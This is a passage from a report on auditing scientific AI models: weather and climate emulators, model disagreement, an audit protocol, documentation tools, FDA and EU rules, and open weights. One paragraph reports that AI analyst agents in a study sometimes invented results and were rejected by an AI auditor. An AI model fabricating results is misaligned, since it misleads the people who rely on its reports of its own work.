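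The number of training runs rises quickly with the number of choices tested. Six yes-or-no choices give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and training each with five seeds takes 320 runs. At three days per run, as for AIFS, those runs would take 960 days on one system. Changing the six choices one at a time takes only 35 runs, or 105 days, but misses cases where two choices have an effect only in combination.

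The ocean emulators show how such a test can mislead. Following earlier work, their developers had left out the flow of fresh water into the ocean from rain, rivers and ice. They trained another version that included it and repeated the mid-Holocene test.

| Region | Correlation without fresh water | Correlation with fresh water |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Atlantic | 0.03 | 0.22 |
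| Indian Ocean | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Southern Ocean | 0.59 | 0.46 |

The emulator with the new input did better in three of the four regions, but the improvement may be chance. When the team ran it with preindustrial fresh water instead of the mid-Holocene values, the results barely changed, so the emulator was not using the information that was supposed to help. The gains in the Pacific and Atlantic are also no larger than the differences between saved versions of the original emulator. Someone who had trained one model of each kind and compared their scores would have credited the new input with the improvement.

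Training access also lets an auditor investigate which examples a prediction depends on. An example's influence is the change in the prediction when developers retrain the model without it. Developers cannot repeat this for millions of examples, so attribution methods estimate the influence from the finished model and its training data. Kelp and colleagues note that these methods now work for models with billions of parameters. They propose using the methods to check whether a forecast of an extreme event depends on physically similar events or on unrelated ones.

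Attribution remains a proposal for Earth science. In the closest case so far, researchers retrained FourCastNet without strong tropical cyclones in its training data, which directly tested the influence of a whole group of examples. An auditor could use attribution to estimate which groups are worth removing, then retrain the model without them to check the estimate.

### Does disagreement between models measure the uncertainty?

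A user who cannot retrain a model can compare it with others whose developers made different choices. If the models disagree, at least some of those choices matter. But agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models may share a mistake:

error of a model = error common to all + error of its own

Disagreement between models reflects only the errors they do not share. If ERA5 is 1 °C too cold in some valley, five emulators trained on it may agree to within 0.1 °C and all be wrong by about 1 °C.

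Landsberg and colleagues compared five AIMIP models with five physics-based ones. For monthly land temperature in 1979–2014, the standard deviation across the models' averages was 0.85 °C in the AI group and 1.48 °C in the physics-based group. The AI models probably agreed more closely because they had all learned the seasonal cycle from the same reference product, ERA5, so their agreement is a poor measure of how uncertain the climate is.

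With the ocean 2 °C warmer, the standard deviation in the AI group rose to 1.19 °C. The uncertainty ranges for the two temperature figures overlap slightly, but disagreement also grew for moisture and for the height of a mid-atmosphere pressure level, where the ranges do not overlap. Much of the effect of the models' choices had not been visible in the historical record, as one would expect from underspecification.

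The size of the disagreement also depends on which models are compared. Landsberg and colleagues left cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 out of their main analysis because both varied too little by chance from run to run. In both models, land also cooled when the ocean was warmer, so including them would probably have increased the disagreement in the warmer runs.

The physics-based group is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty. Compared with ERA5, its range of monthly conditions was too wide, while the AI group's was somewhat too narrow. The physics-based group also had larger average errors. This comparison, too, favours the AI models because it treats ERA5 as the truth. A user can reasonably treat disagreement among a few emulators as a warning, but their spread is not a reliable margin of error for a plan.

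### Using AI agents to find alternative choices

Competent researchers can reach different conclusions from the same dataset. In one study, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Such projects take months or years to organise, but AI agents can now repeat them with far less time and effort.

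Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran almost 5,000 analyses with four language models on three datasets, including the one on referees. For each dataset, every agent received the same data, hypothesis and quantity to estimate, but chose its own methods. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the runs, for example because an agent had invented results. The agents in the remaining runs still disagreed, sometimes about the direction of an effect, because they made different ordinary decisions, such as which variables to control for.

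The share of agents that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between those told it was implausible and those told to search hard for support. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

Other studies found similar disagreement. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports that 150 agents testing six hypotheses about a stock-market dataset disagreed much as human teams do. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents different personas, and the agents reached different, often opposing, conclusions in political science, public health, psychology and biology. Yet 86% of the reports passed an AI review of their methods, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts.

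These agents analysed data and did not build weather or protein models, so the percentages do not apply to such models, but two lessons do. A reviewer who reads only the final report is unlikely to notice that another defensible choice would have reversed the result. Agents can also help an auditor list defensible alternatives and test them, and Miao and colleagues propose a method that samples and logs many plausible analyses for this purpose. The auditor should publish the agents' instructions as well as the results, as Bertran and colleagues recommend, because anyone who controls the instructions can push the results in a preferred direction. Agents based on the same language model may also overlook the same alternatives.

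### Building physics in or checking it afterwards

Some of these faults might never arise if developers built physical laws into their models. They can do this in two ways. A hard constraint makes a violation impossible. For instance, a network can predict all but one of the energy flows and calculate the last so that the total balances. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the loss function:

loss = forecast error + weight × (violation of the law)²

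The model can then still break the law if this reduces the forecast error enough, and the weight is another contestable choice.

Kelp and colleagues consider checking outputs the higher priority for large models. Many atmospheric processes are incompletely known, so developers can impose only some of the relevant laws. Constraints may also prevent a model from learning something unexpected, and in smaller models they have not consistently improved accuracy or stability. O'Loughlin and colleagues emphasise design more, arguing that scientists can better explain a model's behaviour if they build it from parts with a known function. They cite a neural network whose energy-conserving layers give better results.

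Evidence from AIMIP supports building in some physics, because NeuralGCM, which includes physical equations, responded fairly realistically to a warmer ocean. But the equations did not prevent every fault, since the breakdown of one NeuralGCM version, described above, began in the trained part of the model.

A user of a finished model can only check it, and constraints built in by its developers cannot replace those checks. Aurora's developers, for example, could force every concentration to be positive, which would remove the most obvious errors. But Hu and colleagues point out that combinations of gases can be positive and still chemically inconsistent, and these are much harder to detect. Merely replacing negative values with zero would not improve the chemistry, and an auditor would lose the clearest sign of the problem. A hard constraint makes sense for a law that is simple and exact,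 such as conservation of mass.

### A short audit protocol

The tests below are ordered from least to most effort. An auditor should write down the expected result of each test before running it, as was done for the weight maps, because almost any result can look reasonable afterwards.

| Step | Access needed | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Name the decision that depends on the model, the most harmful error, and a result that would rule the model out. | Nobody can name such a result. |
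| 2 | Documents | List the training period, reference product, inputs, loss function and score. | The developer does not disclose the training period or the reference product. |
| 3 | Outputs | Score cases from after the training period against independent measurements. Group them by time, place or similarity, and score a simple baseline too. | The model's lead over the baseline shrinks as cases become less familiar. |
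| 4 | Outputs | Look for impossible values and test one relation that should hold. | Negative concentrations, overlapping atoms or a broken relation |
| 5 | Outputs of other models | Compare the model with one that has a different reference product. | The two would lead to different decisions. |
| 6 | Ability to run the model | Change one input by a small and a large amount, then hold it fixed. Run the test for as long as the intended use. | The response has the wrong direction, or appears when it should not. |
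| 7 | Ability to run the model | Try unfamiliar conditions for which a trusted simulation or measurement exists. | The model does no better than a baseline that ignores the system's current state. |
| 8 | Weights | If a test has failed, look for the part responsible. Compare each edit with a random change and a simple correction. | The random change or the simple correction works just as well. |
| 9 | Training data and code | Retrain the model under the choices most likely to affect the decision, with several seeds for each. | The decision changes with a choice that the evidence does not settle. |

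Steps 1 to 5 require little computing power, and a weather service or small laboratory can do them without the developer's help if it has suitable measurements and another model's forecasts. These steps may be enough for a seven-day temperature forecast that people can check every week. A projection for a much warmer climate also needs steps 6 and 7, because measurements that could reveal a mistake will come too late. If the developer does not let anyone run the model, the user cannot complete those two steps and should not rely on the projection for a decision that would be hard to reverse.

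## What should be documented, and who should decide?

Developers should record each contestable choice, the alternatives they considered, their reason for making it, its known effect and the uses it rules out. The main reporting tools cover only part of this. Developers can make most of the choices, but the people affected should help decide which errors matter most. If a wrong prediction could cause serious harm in a particular use, someone independent should judge whether the model suits that use.

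### What the reporting tools would have revealed

A model card is a short document that developers publish with a model. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, with sections on intended uses, training and test data, performance for different groups, and limitations. *REFORMS* (2023) is a checklist for research in any field that uses machine learning, and the DOME recommendations of 2021 (data, optimisation, model, evaluation) are for biology. For AIMIP, the comparison of climate emulators, Henn and colleagues expect participants to document how they trained, tuned and selected their models, and to release the weights.

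| Tool | What it would have revealed | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | The reference product and intended uses of a weather model | The constant 290 K that cBottle-1.3 receives as the sea temperature on land |
| REFORMS | That constant, because authors must describe how they treat missing values | How the ranking of cell models changes under another score |
| DOME | Overlap between the proteins used for training and testing | The species bias of protein language models, because DOME covers only models trained on labelled examples |
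| AIMIP's rules | The 290 K constant, and the model that had trained on part of the test period (both became public this way) | How much each choice contributed to the cooling of land in a warmer ocean |

AIMIP revealed more than a documentation form could, because its participants also ran the same experiments. Developers can document only what they know, and they would not have known that ACE2.1-ERA5 cools the land when the ocean is warmed if nobody had tested it.

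All four tools require authors to describe what they did, and REFORMS requires them to justify some of it, but none requires them to measure how a rejected option would have changed the results. A wind-farm operator might learn that the loss function gives surface wind a low weight, but not how much this reduced accuracy.

### Do developers follow them?

Evidence on what developers document is patchy. In 2024, Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. Developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. Few of these models are for scientific prediction, so developers of scientific models may document their work better or worse than this. In Earth science, Kelp and colleagues report that developers rarely release preprocessing details, such as how they scaled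 the data, which values they masked and which units they used.

Requiring disclosure seems to help. Tuning was poorly disclosed in the climate-model comparison CMIP5, which did not require it, whereas all the AIMIP teams published their training and inference code. But AIMIP is a small volunteer project, and its participants may be more willing to disclose than most.

Journals could require a completed checklist too, as REFORMS suggests. It also mentions a team that used the CLAIM checklist to decide which papers to include in a systematic review, which gives authors another reason to comply. REFORMS accepts that one more set of standards may seem a burden, especially on top of each field's own rules, but argues that studies in many fields keep finding reproducibility errors in research based on machine learning. A completed checklist can still be wrong, so reviewers need to check some of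 the answers against the code.

### A record of choices

A record of choices would have one entry for each decision that competent people could have made differently. Here is an entry for ACE2.1-ERA5.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | The model does not receive the carbon dioxide concentration. |
| Alternatives | Keep carbon dioxide as an input, as in ACE2-ERA5, or train on simulations in which carbon dioxide and the ocean change independently. AIMIP's rules allow neither. |
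| Reason | AIMIP's organisers expected models to use the steady rise of carbon dioxide as a clock. |
| Known effect | The model warms too little. In 2015–2024, it was 0.60 °C too cold over land, and it cools the land when the ocean is 2 or 4 °C warmer. The missing input is the likely cause of the weak warming trend, but nobody has isolated its effect. |
| Uses ruled out | Projecting land temperatures in a warmer climate, or estimating how much past warming carbon dioxide caused |

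The known effect is the hardest field to complete. For example, ACE2.1-ERA5 and the older ACE2-ERA5 differ in their carbon dioxide input, but also in their training periods and in how they normalise the network's internal values. ACE2.1-ERA5 also no longer feeds its predictions of near-surface air temperature, humidity and wind into the next step. Isolating the effect of the carbon dioxide input would require training two models that differ only in that input.

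Developers can't retrain a model for every entry, so many effects will remain unknown. Writing "unknown" is still useful because users can then see what to test. Developers also need to record inherited choices. For example, a team that copies GraphCast's loss weights should say so and note whether it tried any others.

The last field matters most to users who can't judge the technical details. For Evo 2, it would list exactly which viruses the developers left out.

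### Approval for one purpose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has drafted a method for deciding how much evidence a model needs. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is for companies that use AI results to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under this framework, a model is credible only for a stated purpose, known as its context of use. There are seven steps:

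1. State the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what other evidence will count.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible enough for that risk.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The risk in step 3 depends on how much the answer relies on the model compared with other evidence (model influence) and how serious the results of a wrong answer would be (decision consequence). FDA gives two hypothetical examples.

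| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation for 24 hours? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample from every batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High, because someone could have a life-threatening reaction at home | High, because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors |
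| Model risk | High | Medium |

In step 4, the company describes the model's inputs, loss function and training data, and explains why it chose the dataset and the modelling approach. It also describes how it kept the test data independent and justifies any overlap. FDA may want all of this and more for a high-risk model, but very little for a low-risk one. The list resembles a record of choices, but leaves out the rejected alternatives and their effects.

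A model that falls short in step 7 may still be usable. The company can reduce the model's influence by adding other kinds of evidence, test it more rigorously, add training data, introduce safeguards or change the modelling approach. Otherwise, the company has to revise or give up the intended use.

The ideas behind the first three steps come from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices, so they should work in other fields. If a city wanted to use ACE2.1-ERA5 alone to plan hospital capacity for hotter summers, model influence and decision consequence would both be high, and the land cooling would rule the model out. The same model poses little risk in a research comparison.

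The FDA also recommends monitoring models that stay in use, because their performance can change when the incoming data change. AIFS had this problem in the Arctic after ECMWF's upgrade in May 2026.

Henderson reports in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* that the framework was still a draft more than a year after the comment period closed in April 2025. Even a final version would not be binding. Companies are already using AI without a final framework, and FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* mentions more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023.

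In January 2026, FDA (2026) and the European Medicines Agency released ten shared principles for using AI in drug development. In July, Eglovitch (2026) reported in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that FDA's drug centre also planned guidance on checking AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical studies. But the commissioner and the chief AI officer had left by then, and Bilodeau (2026) describes uncertainty in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* about how fast the agency's AI plans will move. In November, FDA (2026) still listed a regulatory framework for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI, as a key priority.

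The draft does not cover drug discovery. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that Tala Fakhouri, the contact named on the draft, gave predicting how a protein folds as an example of a use outside its scope. FDA would therefore not apply the framework to a company that used AlphaFold 3 to choose a compound, but would still judge the evidence for the resulting drug. That is reasonable for false positives, because laboratory and clinical tests can expose a bad compound. But if the model wrongly rejects a good compound, the company may never test it. Henderson notes that the European agency's framework covers discovery.

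### Research models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An emulator built only for AIMIP would probably qualify, but a weather model that a national service runs for the public would not. Nor would a commercial product qualify just because scientists use it. A model outside the exemption does not necessarily need approval, since the Act's strictest duties apply mainly to uses it classes as high-risk, and weather forecasting as such is not one of them.

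The exemption makes sense because researchers need the freedom to build and compare flawed models. But someone might later use a research model for a practical decision without reassessing it. A record of the modelling choices would help that person, even if the law did not require one.

### Recommendations for Earth science

In October 2026, Kelp and colleagues submitted a white paper to the US National Academies, which were collecting proposals for Earth science from space in 2028–2037. They make three recommendations:

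- **Open datasets for physical tests.** These would combine observations and model output with the quantities that govern them, such as emissions and reaction rates for air pollution. NASA could also host packaged copies of models, so that others could run them and calculate further quantities.
- **A shared reporting standard.** Developers would report, for example, how closely a model conserves mass, whether a set change in emissions produces the expected change in a pollutant, and whether the model's skill holds in extreme conditions.
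- **A research programme on the safety of these models.** It would study what the models represent internally, how fine-tuning changes their physical behaviour, and how they behave in conditions absent from training.

The reporting standard would go further than the checklists by requiring developers to publish test results as well as descriptions. It would also treat preprocessing as part of the model, which matters in cases like the 290 K constant. Kelp and colleagues argue that a standard is much easier to introduce now, while the field is small, than after agencies and companies have adopted many different models.

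### Open and closed weights

Outsiders can test a model's forecasts against new measurements without seeing its weights. Open models are therefore not always necessary for verifying that a prediction can be trusted, though Kelp and colleagues consider them a precondition. But the more demanding audit tests require the weights, or at least permission to run the model, and the developer can withdraw that permission.

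Open weights don't show whether a protein in a test had a close relative in the training data, so auditors also need the training details, as Kelp and colleagues acknowledge. Terms of use also differ. Most of the AIMIP code has a standard open-source licence, but NVIDIA released the code for cBottle-1.3 under its own evaluation licence.

The main argument for keeping some models closed is that people could misuse them. A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, and anyone with enough data and computing power can fine-tune them. For example, someone could train Evo 2 on the viruses its developers left out. Kelp and colleagues cite two Nature articles on such risks. Gal and Casper (2025) argue that AI systems anyone can adapt bring big opportunities and even bigger risks, while Nuruzzaman Nobel and Tan (2026) favour releasing open weights in stages. Companies also have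 a commercial reason for secrecy, because competitors could copy a model that was expensive to develop.

The risk of misuse is a much weaker argument against releasing the weights of weather and climate models, so open weights are a sensible default there. For models that can design genomes, a developer could instead let independent auditors run the model and inspect the training data in confidence, though everyone else would then have to trust the auditors.

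Independent tests also require independent data. Kelp and colleagues warn that private companies are taking over more Earth observation, while the public institutions that provide open data are under pressure. Without open observations, someone with an open model could check little more than whether its outputs are physically consistent.

### Leaving the choices to experts

Letting developers decide and publish a record of their choices takes the least effort. They mainly need time to write the record and measure the effects of those choices. This approach works well for details such as how to normalise a network's internal values, where developers know most and few users have a preference.

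Disclosure works less well when developers have to decide whose needs come first. *Value management and model pluralism in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2021) uses the term "epistemic inequality" for the risk that models will be most accurate for the places and concerns that matter to their builders. Of 23 models selected for CMIP5, seven came from the United States and none from Africa or South America. Groups in Brazil, India and South Africa, among others, joined the next round. Disclosure alone does not remove the inequality, because a Kenyan farmer who learns that a model's developers gave local rainfall a low priority still has a poor forecast.

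### Keeping several models

Jebeile and Crucifix want sets of models to reflect a wider range of priorities, an approach they call value management. They treat the models in a set as expert judgments, each shaped by the history and interests of a research centre, so choosing the models is like choosing the members of an expert panel. Scientists often treat the models instead as rival guesses at the one correct model.

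One suggestion is to start with how scientists evaluate models, because outsiders already do much of this work and developers tend to fix the faults that outsiders publicise. A country can apply its own criteria, as the team behind Switzerland's climate scenarios did when it took a set of European regional models and removed those that simulated unrealistic build-ups of snow in the Alps. A country with other concerns could make a different selection from the same set. However, a smaller set gives a less reliable estimate of uncertainty.

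Cost is a serious obstacle for physics-based models. Baldissera Pacchetti, Jebeile and Thompson (2024), in *For a Pluralism of Climate Modelling Strategies*, cite a proposal for three to five centres that would model the climate in kilometre-scale detail. Each would cost €300 million a year, for a total of €0.9 billion to €1.5 billion. They would rather funders divide funding fairly, but not necessarily equally, among several approaches, including machine learning, simpler models of the whole Earth system, and storylines, which are physically plausible accounts of how events could unfold.

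AI makes it cheaper to build a variety of models. A weather service could afford to train several versions of a model like AIFS with different loss weights. But these versions would still share any errors in their reference product, as the AIMIP models do. Avoiding this would require other reference products, which are much more expensive to create than another set of loss weights.

The main objection is that someone would have to enforce the variety, and Jebeile and Crucifix recognise that this could interfere with the independence of research centres. They therefore prefer to encourage it indirectly, for example through the topics of IPCC reports. They also accept that more varied models may give a wider range of projections, but argue that such a range can be more reliable because it includes uncertainty that earlier models missed. The wider range is more reliable only if the added models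 are sound. An emulator that wrongly cools the land would also widen the range, but would give planners no useful information about the climate.

### Involving the people affected

Jebeile and Crucifix also suggest that policymakers or panels of citizens help set the criteria for evaluating models, which would put the aims approach into practice. Citizens can say which places, variables and errors matter most to them without having an opinion on network design. The researchers in India's monsoon programme, for example, could have used their focus groups to ask farmers how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed onset.

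Participation takes time and money, and the people with the most to lose are often the hardest to reach. The philosopher Sandra Harding also warned that institutions may include only the least critical members of an excluded group, who know that their place depends on not making trouble. Jebeile and Crucifix therefore propose that groups of scientists from underrepresented communities review model development together. The philosopher S. Andrew Schroeder objects that scientists would carry a moral burden if they had to present results according to values they do not share. Documenting whose values each decision reflects could ease this burden.

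### Who should do what

Developers should keep the record while they build the model, because they may later forget why they rejected an option. They should publish it with the preprocessing details and the results of standard physical tests, and name the uses they know to be unsafe.

Users should specify which decision depends on the model and which error they most want to avoid. An organisation that passes predictions on, such as a weather service or an agriculture ministry, also has to test the model locally and ask the recipients what they need. It would be unreasonable to expect this work from each farmer who receives a prediction by text message.

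Funders can make the record a condition of a grant. They should also pay for independent measurements, alternative reference products and public participation, since a single developer has little reason to provide these for everyone. Regulators should demand more evidence when the possible harm is greater, and require developers of closed, high-risk models to give auditors access.

Anyone who puts a model to a new use should be responsible for reassessing it, because the original developers may not know about that use.
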